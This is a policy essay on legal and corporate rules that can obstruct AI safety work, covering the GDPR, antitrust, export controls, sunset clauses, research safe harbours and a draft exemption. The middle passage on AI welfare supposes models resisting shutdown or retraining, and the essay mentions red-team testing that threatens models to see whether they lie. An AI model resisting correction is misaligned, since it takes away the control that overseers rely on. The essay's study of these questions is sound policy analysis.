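The GDPR protects conversations about suicide more strongly because they reveal information about health. A company may use such data without consent to save a life only if the person is incapable of consenting. A teenager who is typing messages can usually respond to a request for consent, so this exception may not apply. Companies can ask users in advance for permission to look for signs of crisis, but those who refuse may include some who most need help. It is therefore plausible that the GDPR conflicts with monitoring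 for suicide risk. The confidentiality rule that applied to messaging apps is probably less of a problem, since a chatbot is not another person.

#### Monitoring staff

AI companies also have reason to watch their own employees, who could steal a model or misuse one before release, but European human rights law limits how they can do it. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages and dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him about the extent of the monitoring or could have used a less intrusive method. In 2019 the European court accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket, where the manager had found large unexplained losses and filmed the tills for ten days. Limited monitoring for a specific reason is therefore easier to justify than reading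 everything in case it reveals wrongdoing.

German law could also delay the monitoring of AI agents. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, a body elected by employees, before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to systems capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The rule could therefore cover logs of an AI agent's actions, because they also record what employees asked the agent to do. A company might have to negotiate for months before using software it bought to detect misbehaving agents.

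That delay is plausible, and the works council would have reason to object, because a company that stores every instruction could later use the log to find slow workers. An agreement that lets security staff but not managers read the log would remove most of the objection.

### Antitrust law and safety cooperation

Competing AI companies could make their models safer by working together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways, including testing each other's models, telling each other about accidents, sharing computing power for safety work, and agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. Antitrust law, which protects customers from agreements between rivals, could hinder this cooperation. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action may deter companies even where their fears are not well founded.

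The antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. American courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits and harms to competition, but they condemn some agreements almost automatically, including promises between rivals simply to produce less. Sharing test results therefore looks much safer than a joint pause, which is a promise not to produce something.

Safety is a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard a case about an American engineering society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to shoddy, dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and judges could not reopen the question case by case. Courts can therefore count an agreement's harm to competition while ignoring the accidents it might prevent.

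The court had reason to be strict, because companies can also cooperate to avoid safety measures. In 1969 the US government accused the big carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would have reduced it. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. If AI companies were free to agree on safety standards, they could likewise agree on low ones, or on ones too expensive for small competitors to meet.

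#### What has gone ahead anyway

The milder kinds of cooperation already happen. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, announced an agreement to share safety information. Antitrust law did not prevent either arrangement, though it may have kept them smaller.

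AI companies may now be less certain about what cooperation competition law allows. Until 2024, the US competition authorities had general guidelines on when rivals could cooperate, which acknowledged that cooperation may benefit customers. That same year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what the industry could do together on safety.

Antitrust law seems more likely to block a pause than any other measure, but competition also discourages one. A company that pauses alone loses customers to those that continue, so each has a reason to continue even if the law permits a pause. The companies could solve this themselves only through a binding agreement, which is what antitrust lawyers worry about most between competitors. A government order for every company to pause would avoid both problems. Felstead makes a similar point about the EU AI Act, which raises safety standards for all developers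 of the most powerful models at once, so they do not need to agree among themselves.

Competition law could therefore plausibly conflict with a joint pause, but for testing and accident reports the obstacle is mostly developers' fear of the law. In July 2026 four members of Congress, two from each party, introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour. Its main target is distillation by foreign rivals, so it would probably not cover a joint pause.

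### Rules that protect AI models

In October 2026 Anthropic adopted a rule for the benefit of its models, banning "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them from 12 November, Business Standard reported. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

A ban on needless cruelty to AI models could obstruct safety testing. Testers insult models, threaten to delete them and trap them in hopeless situations to see whether they lie or lash out, and a reader of the transcript might mistake this for cruelty. Anthropic prevented most of this conflict by exempting research, and its rule applies only in extreme cases. An amateur who bullies a model to find its weak points may be less sure that the rule allows it, though she could argue that a test with a purpose is not needless.

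Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, objects more broadly, arguing that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He worries that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. A model that has learned to value its own welfare might treat being switched off or retrained as a harm, and resist it.

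This is a serious argument about training, but it applies only indirectly to Anthropic's ban, which restricts what users do. A company could forbid cruelty to its models without teaching them anything about their own welfare. But the ban is hard to keep out of training completely, because models learn from public text, which now includes it.

Others doubt that a model that cares about its own welfare must resist correction. People can care about their own lives and still accept a court's judgment or a doctor's advice, so a developer could try to train a model that has interests and accepts correction. Training a model to deny that it has interests might teach it to hide any it has, and a model that hides things is harder to monitor.

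In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with Toni Sims, accept that there is a tension, because common safety methods such as confining a model, deceiving it and altering its values would raise ethical questions if models had moral status. A future law that gave models strong protection could therefore block safety work, although Anthropic's policy does not.

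Developers could test part of Suleyman's claim by training two copies of a model, one of them on documents saying that its welfare matters, and comparing how often each tries to avoid being shut down. This would show whether such training makes models harder to control, though not whether they can suffer.

### Whether firm limits come too early

Many of these conflicts are about whether lawmakers should set firm limits before they know what AI will do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet they were split over "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments.

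One researcher said that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development", and that lines set too late would be useless. Another expected any threshold chosen now to look silly later, because AI might cross it without much happening. A forecaster said that a vague line, such as "no self-improvement", is impossible to enforce, since even ordinary programming tools improve AI a little. The forecaster added that a more precise line, such as a test score, can be enforced but may have little to do with the danger.

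Almost all the researchers favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how much AI research a company has automated. Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers a competitive market of independent testers.

The interviews are useful for their arguments but are weak evidence of how common those views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. Eleven of the 25 interviewees worked or had worked for the companies that red lines would restrict. The interviews also took place before the incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

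Those incidents persuaded some groups that transparency is not enough. In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding government standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. Mandatory reporting would address that problem, but it would not by itself stop a model that the reports showed to be dangerous.

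#### Abiri's argument

The law professor Gilad Abiri is suspicious of the idea that safety rules endanger safety. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he describes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and be secure. He thinks this belief survives because it suits technology companies, which prefer freedom from regulation, and politicians, who prefer simple stories.

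Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and then attacks three assumptions:

- Deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. He replies that AI spreads too fast, and cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. He replies that clear rules often help companies, whereas uncertainty about liability paralyses them.
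- Faster development makes a country safer. He replies that it spreads the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and in the long run leads to systems that nobody can control.

In May 2025 the US House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters defended as necessary for beating China, but it did not become law. The Center for American Progress's *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* argues that a bill to promote innovation would allow broad federal deregulation. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) similarly argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress could make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release.

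None of these proposals was an exception for a particular protective measure. The ban on state laws would have removed rules unrelated to defence as well as any related to it. A hospital that wants permission to use one model against one kind of attack is asking for a much narrower exception, and Abiri's argument does not refute the case for it. Officials also cite security as a reason to restrict AI, as the Commerce Department did with its export order in June 2026.

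#### How the two arguments fare against the provisions

The researchers' warning about early limits applies only weakly to the EU AI Act. The Act's firmest limit examined here, the ban on inferring emotions, has exceptions for the clearest protective uses, and the measures it still blocks may not work. The warning applies more strongly to limits on capability growth, because CAISI would have to choose what to measure and could choose badly. But the SAFE AI Act would let the regulator set limits instead of writing a number into law, which partly answers the objection to rigid thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's July text used a threshold based on deaths and damage, which should stay useful for longer than a test score.

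Abiri is right to be suspicious of broad claims that rules endanger security. No provision examined here, in AI law or company policy, has yet led to a documented case of blocked defence, and most already exempt the obvious protective uses. The lack of documented cases offers only limited reassurance, however, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, the American bills are not law, and Anthropic's ban is less than a month old.

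He uses evidence about how fast AI spreads to argue that deregulation gives little lasting advantage if rivals catch up within months. He does not add, when setting out this argument, that defenders would then have better tools than attackers for only those months. A three-month wait for approval could use up half of a six-month lead.

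## How rules can leave room for later safety measures

In the table's cases, fixing a rule that blocked a safety measure has taken from five days to more than 17 years, measured from roughly when people publicly recognised the conflict.

| Blocked measure | How the rule blocked it | Who could change the rule | Remedy | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned burning (US) | Smoke from burns counted against a state, while wildfire smoke usually did not | EPA and Congress | Exemption by purpose | At least 10 years, unfinished |
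| Storing carbon dioxide under the seabed | It counted as dumping | The treaty's parties, through an annex | Addition to a technical list | 100 days after adoption |
| Exporting carbon dioxide for storage | A ban covered all waste exports | Two-thirds of the parties | Provisional application | 10 years; the amendment is still pending after 17 |
| Vaccine trials (EU) | Each country required its own GMO consent | European Parliament and governments | Emergency derogation | 31 days |
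| Hospital coronavirus tests (US) | Laboratories needed authorisation first | FDA | Permission to test while applying | 25 days; research laboratories stayed excluded |
| Testing other people's computers (UK) | A ban covered all unauthorised access | Parliament | Planned defence for accredited researchers | 6 years, unfinished |
| Reporting software flaws abroad | The wording covered exploits | 41 governments, by consensus | Exemption by purpose | About 2½ years |
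| Defensive use of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Every foreign user needed a licence | One US department | Named users, then withdrawal | 14 days, then 18 |
| Scanning messages for abuse images (EU) | Its legality was uncertain | European Parliament and governments | Temporary derogation | 10 months, and 118 days after it lapsed |
| Testing AI models for abuse images (UK) | A failed safeguard could make the tester a criminal | Parliament and ministers | Authorised testers | About a year, unfinished |
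| AI analysis of an attack log | Filters mistook it for an attack | The AI companies | Verified access | 5 days, for Hugging Face |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. The 31 days for vaccine trials are counted from the Commission's proposal, although national authorities had already tried to simplify the process.

How long it takes to change a rule depends in large part on how many people have to agree. The London Protocol is close to a controlled comparison, because its parties amended an annex to allow carbon storage and an article to allow carbon exports, and only the annex amendment is in force. Disagreement also slows changes, which helps explain why the EU's derogation for scanning messages took so much longer than the one for vaccine trials.

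A fast repair may also be easy to undo. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, could lift his export order in 18 days because he had imposed it alone, and he can reimpose it the same way. Apart from the change to the London Protocol's annex, every repair completed within a year was either temporary or made by a single body that could reverse it.

### Exemptions by purpose

A purpose-based exemption lifts a rule for acts that serve a stated protective aim. It works best when an outsider can check the aim against facts, such as who received a report of a security flaw (under the 2017 export exemption) or when the researcher sent it (under Portugal's law). An exemption that depends only on intent is much weaker, because anyone can claim good intentions.

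Exemptions can also fail by keeping the old rule's assumptions, as the Clean Air Act's exemption for unpreventable events did for planned burning. A drafter could catch this mistake by trying to fill in an exemption application for the most obvious protective act.

### Emergency derogations

A derogation needs a trigger, an end and someone to declare both. Lawmakers can write the derogation before an emergency, as the EU has proposed with its fast track for vaccine trials. The end is harder to get right. The GMO derogation, for example, was closed ten months late.

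People also become attached to temporary measures. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) describes three survey experiments that asked Jewish Israelis whether the security service should be allowed to use physical force when interrogating terrorism suspects. In one experiment, 1,206 people read versions of the policy that differed in how long it would last and how long it had already been in place. People were more willing to extend an existing policy than to approve a new one. They were also more willing to approve a temporary policy when the researchers presented it as a compromise.

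The researchers did not tell participants whether the existing policy had worked, so some may have had a sensible reason to prefer it, assuming that a policy already in use had passed some scrutiny. Legislators might behave differently from survey participants, although Motsenok and colleagues cite case studies in which legislators extended counterterrorism measures without further deliberation.

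Although these measures restricted rights and a derogation from a safety rule removes a protection, either could stay in place through the same habit. A derogation should therefore require officials to collect the evidence they would need to decide whether to extend it. The GMO derogation did not include this requirement.

### Verified access

Verified access helps in an emergency only if users are verified beforehand, so a law could let hospitals, utilities and security firms enrol in advance. Verification still excludes honest people who lack the right documents, and Britain's planned legal defence for accredited researchers would have the same problem.

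Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, analysts at Georgetown University, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that limits on access to AI models can only be temporary, because other developers soon catch up. They want the government to measure how exposed systems are, test them under attack and shorten recovery times. If they are right, a law could relax its limits on a model once openly available models can do the same things. By then the limits would do little to slow attackers, though they might still hinder defenders who cannot run an open model themselves.

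### Counting harm on both sides

Lawmakers can require officials to weigh the harm from withholding a measure as well as the harm from allowing it. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* argues that energy officials should ask which choice is the precautionary one. Opponents of nuclear power invoked precaution in the early 1990s because of accidents and long-lived waste. The OECD thinks climate change makes it legitimate to ask whether precaution now favours keeping reactors.

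The OECD would first ask whether a technology can credibly help against the larger risk. If it can, officials should regulate it in the ordinary way or, if the potential harm justifies it, restrict it, monitor it strictly and introduce it gradually. The first step would exclude measures that lack good evidence of reducing the larger risk, however serious that risk is.

None of the repairs in the table depended on such a duty, so there is little evidence of how well it works. The OECD itself reports that governments apply precaution with wide discretion, often in heavily politicised decisions. An official who has already decided to refuse could complete both sides of the account and still refuse. Publishing the estimate would at least let courts and journalists see what she assumed about the harm from delay.

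The writer Nassim Taleb and his colleagues, whom the OECD quotes, object on principle to weighing benefits against harms when one possible outcome is ruin. They think officials should rule out any action that could lead to it. This is good advice when only one option carries that danger, but when doing nothing could also end in ruin, officials have to compare the risks of acting and of doing nothing.

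### Lists that are easier to change than the law

Legislators can put principles in the main text of a law and technical details in a list that a smaller body can amend. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) says the EU AI Act is difficult to amend but that secondary legislation can change certain key provisions. Technical standards and a code of practice for general-purpose models can change too.

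Putting details in a list that is easy to amend works only if the drafters correctly predict which parts of the rule will need to change. The London Protocol's drafters foresaw that the list of permitted materials would need to change, but not that the export ban would. Such lists also make protections easier to remove, because an industry may only have to persuade a technical committee rather than a parliament. One safeguard is to let the committee add a protective use to the list but require a full vote to weaken the conditions attached to it.

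### Scheduled review

A review clause requires officials to evaluate a rule, whereas a sunset clause ends the rule unless legislators renew it (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses*). Governments have promised reviews for decades, often with little result. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives for revising existing rules, most of them on health, safety or the environment. They could not confirm that six of the promised review cycles had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety regulator studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust one. Only five initiatives both produced new knowledge and used it.

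The search was informal, and some programmes the researchers could not confirm may have existed. But the five successes show what a working review looks like. The most developed is the EPA's review of its air quality limits, which Congress required every five years. The EPA often ran late and started several reviews only because courts ordered it to. Even so, it used the reviews to tighten some limits, relax others, and shift regulation from visible smoke towards the smallest particles, which do more harm. Congress also funded ten years of research for the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues point out that people have little reason to fund research on a decision if nobody plans to reopen it.

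Yet those air quality reviews did not solve the problem with planned burning. They assess how much harm particles do, while a separate rule determines how smoke from burns is treated. Better knowledge of the harm led to a lower limit, which made burning harder. To find a blocked measure, reviewers have to ask what a rule stops people from doing as well as what it protects them from.

In air safety, accidents rather than scheduled dates prompt reviews. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil air accident in the United States, and also looks at near misses. Congress made it fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 airliners and critics said the aviation regulator had resisted the board's advice. The board has made well over 10,000 recommendations, and authorities have adopted more than 80% of them. A similar body for AI could investigate episodes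 like Hugging Face's, in which a safeguard obstructed a defender, as well as accidents that safeguards failed to prevent.

In all five successes, one group assessed the evidence and another decided what to do with the rule. Outsiders usually had to impose the arrangement, because regulators have reasons to dislike it. Companies may delay complying with a rule that might soon change, and an agency that reverses itself can look weak. Reviews also cost money. Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules* warns that they take up scarce staff time and, if done badly, can produce harmful changes.

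An AI rule could go out of date well before a five-year review. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on the certification of aviation software, proposes that every AI governance document state which events require a new review, the maximum time between reviews, and who must start them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* favors open-ended standards that don't specify in advance what information should lead a regulator to act. The two proposals are compatible if the law sets when a review must begin and leaves its outcome open. For example, the law could require a review within a month of the release of an open-weight model that matches a restricted one.

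### Sunset clauses

Underhill and Ayres (2022) observe in *Sunsets Are for Suckers* that a sunset clause puts the burden of persuasion on whoever wants renewal. If a safety rule is set to expire, its defenders therefore have to win a vote to keep the protection, but if an exception to the rule is set to expire, the people who use the exception have to win the vote.

For a rule against serious harm, it is usually safer to put the expiry date on the exception, because the protection then returns if legislators fail to agree. The drawback is that a useful exception can lapse by accident, as the EU's permission to scan messages did. If an exception must be renewed every two years, and each renewal has a 90% chance of passing on time, the chance of at least one lapse in ten years is about 41%. A single automatic extension of six months would have covered the 118-day gap in 2026. It would also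 have somewhat reduced the pressure on negotiators, which opponents of scanning might not have welcomed.

Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, reports that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to a common assumption. Temporary laws had grown from 3.49% of all new laws in the first parliament to 15.41% in the nineteenth. But he found that legislators' use of them differed greatly from the theory that temporary laws let governments experiment and learn.

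A study of American states from 1963 to 2022 is more favourable to sunsets. According to Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, they work best when legislators believe the expiry is real and renewal takes an active choice. Otherwise the expiry dates become symbolic. One of the study's authors works at the Cicero Institute, whose *New Research* presents the study as a test of whether sunsets make government leaner and more efficient, which is a different question from whether they make people safer.

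Sunset clauses may not make a law easier to pass either. Underhill and Ayres showed 1,639 American adults proposed laws with and without sunset clauses, and the clauses did not raise support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones.

In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, the economist Scott Wallsten explains that temporary programmes survive because the people who benefit organise long before anyone has good evidence of the results. He describes an American scheme for sharing radio frequencies that officials introduced as an experiment. More than a decade later, specialists still could not agree on how to measure its success. By contrast, the US patent office ended a pilot programme in 2024, after many extensions, because the programme had never gained enough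 supporters to force a renewal.

Wallsten advises deciding beforehand what result would end the programme, how it would end and who has to prove their case, but he doubts that politicians can make such promises credible. For a safety exception, they could at least write a number into the law, such as how many proven abuses would suspend the exception. Anyone who wanted to ignore that number would then have to do so openly.

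### Safe harbours for testing AI models

Testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon usually means breaking the company's rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and found that the terms of service forbade much of this work. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

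No one knows how much research these rules prevented. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who acknowledge that these discussions leave out people who were too worried to start research.

They propose that companies make two commitments:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue anyone who tests its models in good faith and follows its policy on disclosing flaws.
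- **A technical safe harbour.** The company tries not to penalise such researchers' accounts, and restores any that it suspends by mistake. A university or non-profit could vet researchers beforehand, or an independent body could review suspensions afterwards.

In return, researchers would have to test only the permitted systems, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. They would keep dangerous details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop testing if they came across other people's private data.

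The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision for themselves, and a company embarrassed by a finding is a poor judge of the person who made it. Longpre and colleagues argue that the scheme would not help attackers, because anyone who breaks the conditions loses the protection. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for account suspensions, because an attacker posing as a researcher could keep using the model during an investigation. Vetting researchers beforehand would reduce that danger.

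#### What companies have done

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which also argues for it.

In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard pledge that any business can adopt, promising not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if somebody else does (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control. OpenAI chooses the members of its testing network and decides which of them get work. Anthropic asks researchers to give it notice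 before disclosing a flaw, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

#### What governments have done

A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't stop prosecutors from charging them. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the US Justice Department's policy of not charging good-faith security researchers doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. A test for racial bias, for example, may have nothing to do with security. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reports that the department was updating its guidance on disclosing flaws, but HackerOne was still asking for clarity in 2026.

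US copyright law also restricts people who bypass technical locks. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research on generative AI, on the advice of the Copyright Office. The Office thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms, not from that law. Britain has gone further and legislated to allow authorised tests for abuse images, though ministers have not yet authorised any testers.

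In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want safe harbours to cover professional auditors too. An auditor might be sued for far more than its fee if its honest report lowers a developer's share price, so it might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. But they warn against a "liability gap", in which neither the developer nor the auditor has to pay for harm that an audit should have caught. They would therefore protect only auditors who can show they followed good practice.

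### Loopholes and pressure

All these remedies create ways around a rule, and the people it restrains are often best placed to use them. A large company can pay lawyers to fit its product to an exemption, while a small hospital may not know the exemption exists. People also attach unrelated requests to exceptions, such as the heat and drought provision in the House bill on planned burning.

The risks from small exceptions also add up. If ten exceptions each have a 5% chance a year of allowing a serious abuse, the chance that at least one will allow it that year is about 40%. Legislators who consider each exception separately may find all ten reasonable without noticing the combined risk.

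A rule is also most valuable when people are most tempted to break it. Suppose a law forbids a company to release a model before outsiders have tested it, and a rival is about to release a better one. If the regulator grants exceptions for urgent defensive needs, the company will probably claim to have one. It will make its case during a crisis, when officials have little time and politicians want action. Companies that expect an exception may also prepare less, and then cite their lack of preparation as a reason to grant it.

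This argument is convincing for some harms. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a firm ban on publishing the weights of the most dangerous models may work better than judging each case under pressure, even if the ban is occasionally wrong. The argument is weaker when officials can end an exception quickly and undo most of the harm. Rigid rules can also fail under pressure, because people may start to ignore them or campaign to abolish them.

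Four safeguards make exceptions harder to abuse, but each has limits.

Logging lets inspectors check afterwards how a company used an exception. It protects well against habitual cheating but poorly against a single catastrophic act. If inspectors examine a random tenth of all uses, and a company abuses the exception 20 times, there is about an 88% chance that they will inspect at least one of the abuses. If the company abuses it only once, the chance is 10%.

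Fewer people can abuse a narrow exception. But a narrow exception also brings back the original problem, because drafters who did not foresee one protective measure will probably not foresee the next.

Independent approval keeps the decision away from people who profit from it. But an approver may take too long, become friendly with the applicants, or refuse too often for fear of blame.

Putting the burden of proof on the user means officials don't have to disprove every claim of good intentions. But it also favours people who have good records and money for lawyers, and some honest defenders have neither.

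### A draft exemption

Suppose a law forbids anyone to use or supply an AI model above a set level of hacking ability without a licence, and a licence takes three months. An exemption for defence and monitoring might read:

1. Anyone may use such a model without a licence to investigate, stop or repair an attack on a computer system, or to monitor an AI system for dangerous behaviour. The user must run that system or have written permission from whoever does.
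2. This exemption does not allow anyone to enter another person's system without permission or to publish a model's weights.
3. Within 24 hours of starting, the user must tell the regulator which system is involved and who is responsible. The user must keep a full log for two years and send the regulator a digital fingerprint of it each day.
4. The regulator must inspect a random tenth of all uses. In a dispute, the user must prove that they met these conditions. Nobody who met them is liable for lacking a licence.
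5. In an emergency, the regulator may let a developer supply an unlicensed model to named defenders for 30 days, from the developer's own servers, after an independent assessor has tested it. The regulator must decide within 72 hours and publish the harm it expects from allowing the supply and from refusing it. It may extend the permission once.
6. The regulator must publish the number of uses and proven abuses each year. The exemption ends after four years unless the legislature renews it. If the legislature has not voted by then, the exemption continues for six months, once only.

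#### An incident responder

Late on a Friday, a hospital hires an outside expert to investigate a break-in. She has already downloaded an open-weight model that the law covers. An email from the hospital's administrator gives her written permission, so she can start immediately. The log stays at the hospital. The regulator receives only the log's fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if somebody edited the log. The regulator learns nothing about patients from this code.

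If the trail leads to another company's server, she has to stop and contact that company or the police. This limit in the draft sacrifices some useful intelligence to keep intruders from using the exemption. The draft's weak point is the 24-hour notice, because a tired responder could forget to send it and lose her protection. A small fine for late notice would be better.

#### A false claim of defence

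A company might want to build and sell hacking tools and say its work is defensive. If it tries the tools on other people's systems, it fails the first condition, so nobody has to argue about its motives.

The draft would let some abuse through. A cleverer company would stage an attack on its own network, which it has permission to do as the owner, and have the model write exploits as part of the "investigation". An inspector would find weeks of exploit writing in the log and very little repair, and the company would have to explain why. But the chance of an inspection is only one in ten. If the tools are worth £1 million and an inspection is the only way of getting caught, the fine has to be more than £10 million to make the fraud unprofitable. The company could also leave its worst work out of the log, since the fingerprint reveals later changes but not omissions.

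#### An urgent release

Suppose attackers are shutting down water utilities, and a developer has an unreleased model that can find the flaws the attackers are using. The developer asks to sell it to everyone at once. The regulator can refuse that request but let the affected utilities use the model within three days instead of three months.

An assessor can't find every fault in 72 hours, but the risk is lower than in a public release because the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can cut off a user who misuses it. Small utilities may have nobody who can operate the model, so the regulator should also name a response team that can help them.

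The draft does not say what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. A staff shortage at the office would allow the release of a dangerous model if silence counted as approval, or leave the utilities exposed if it counted as refusal. For a model that can break into computer networks, refusal is safer, but the legislature would then have to pay for assessors who can work through a weekend.
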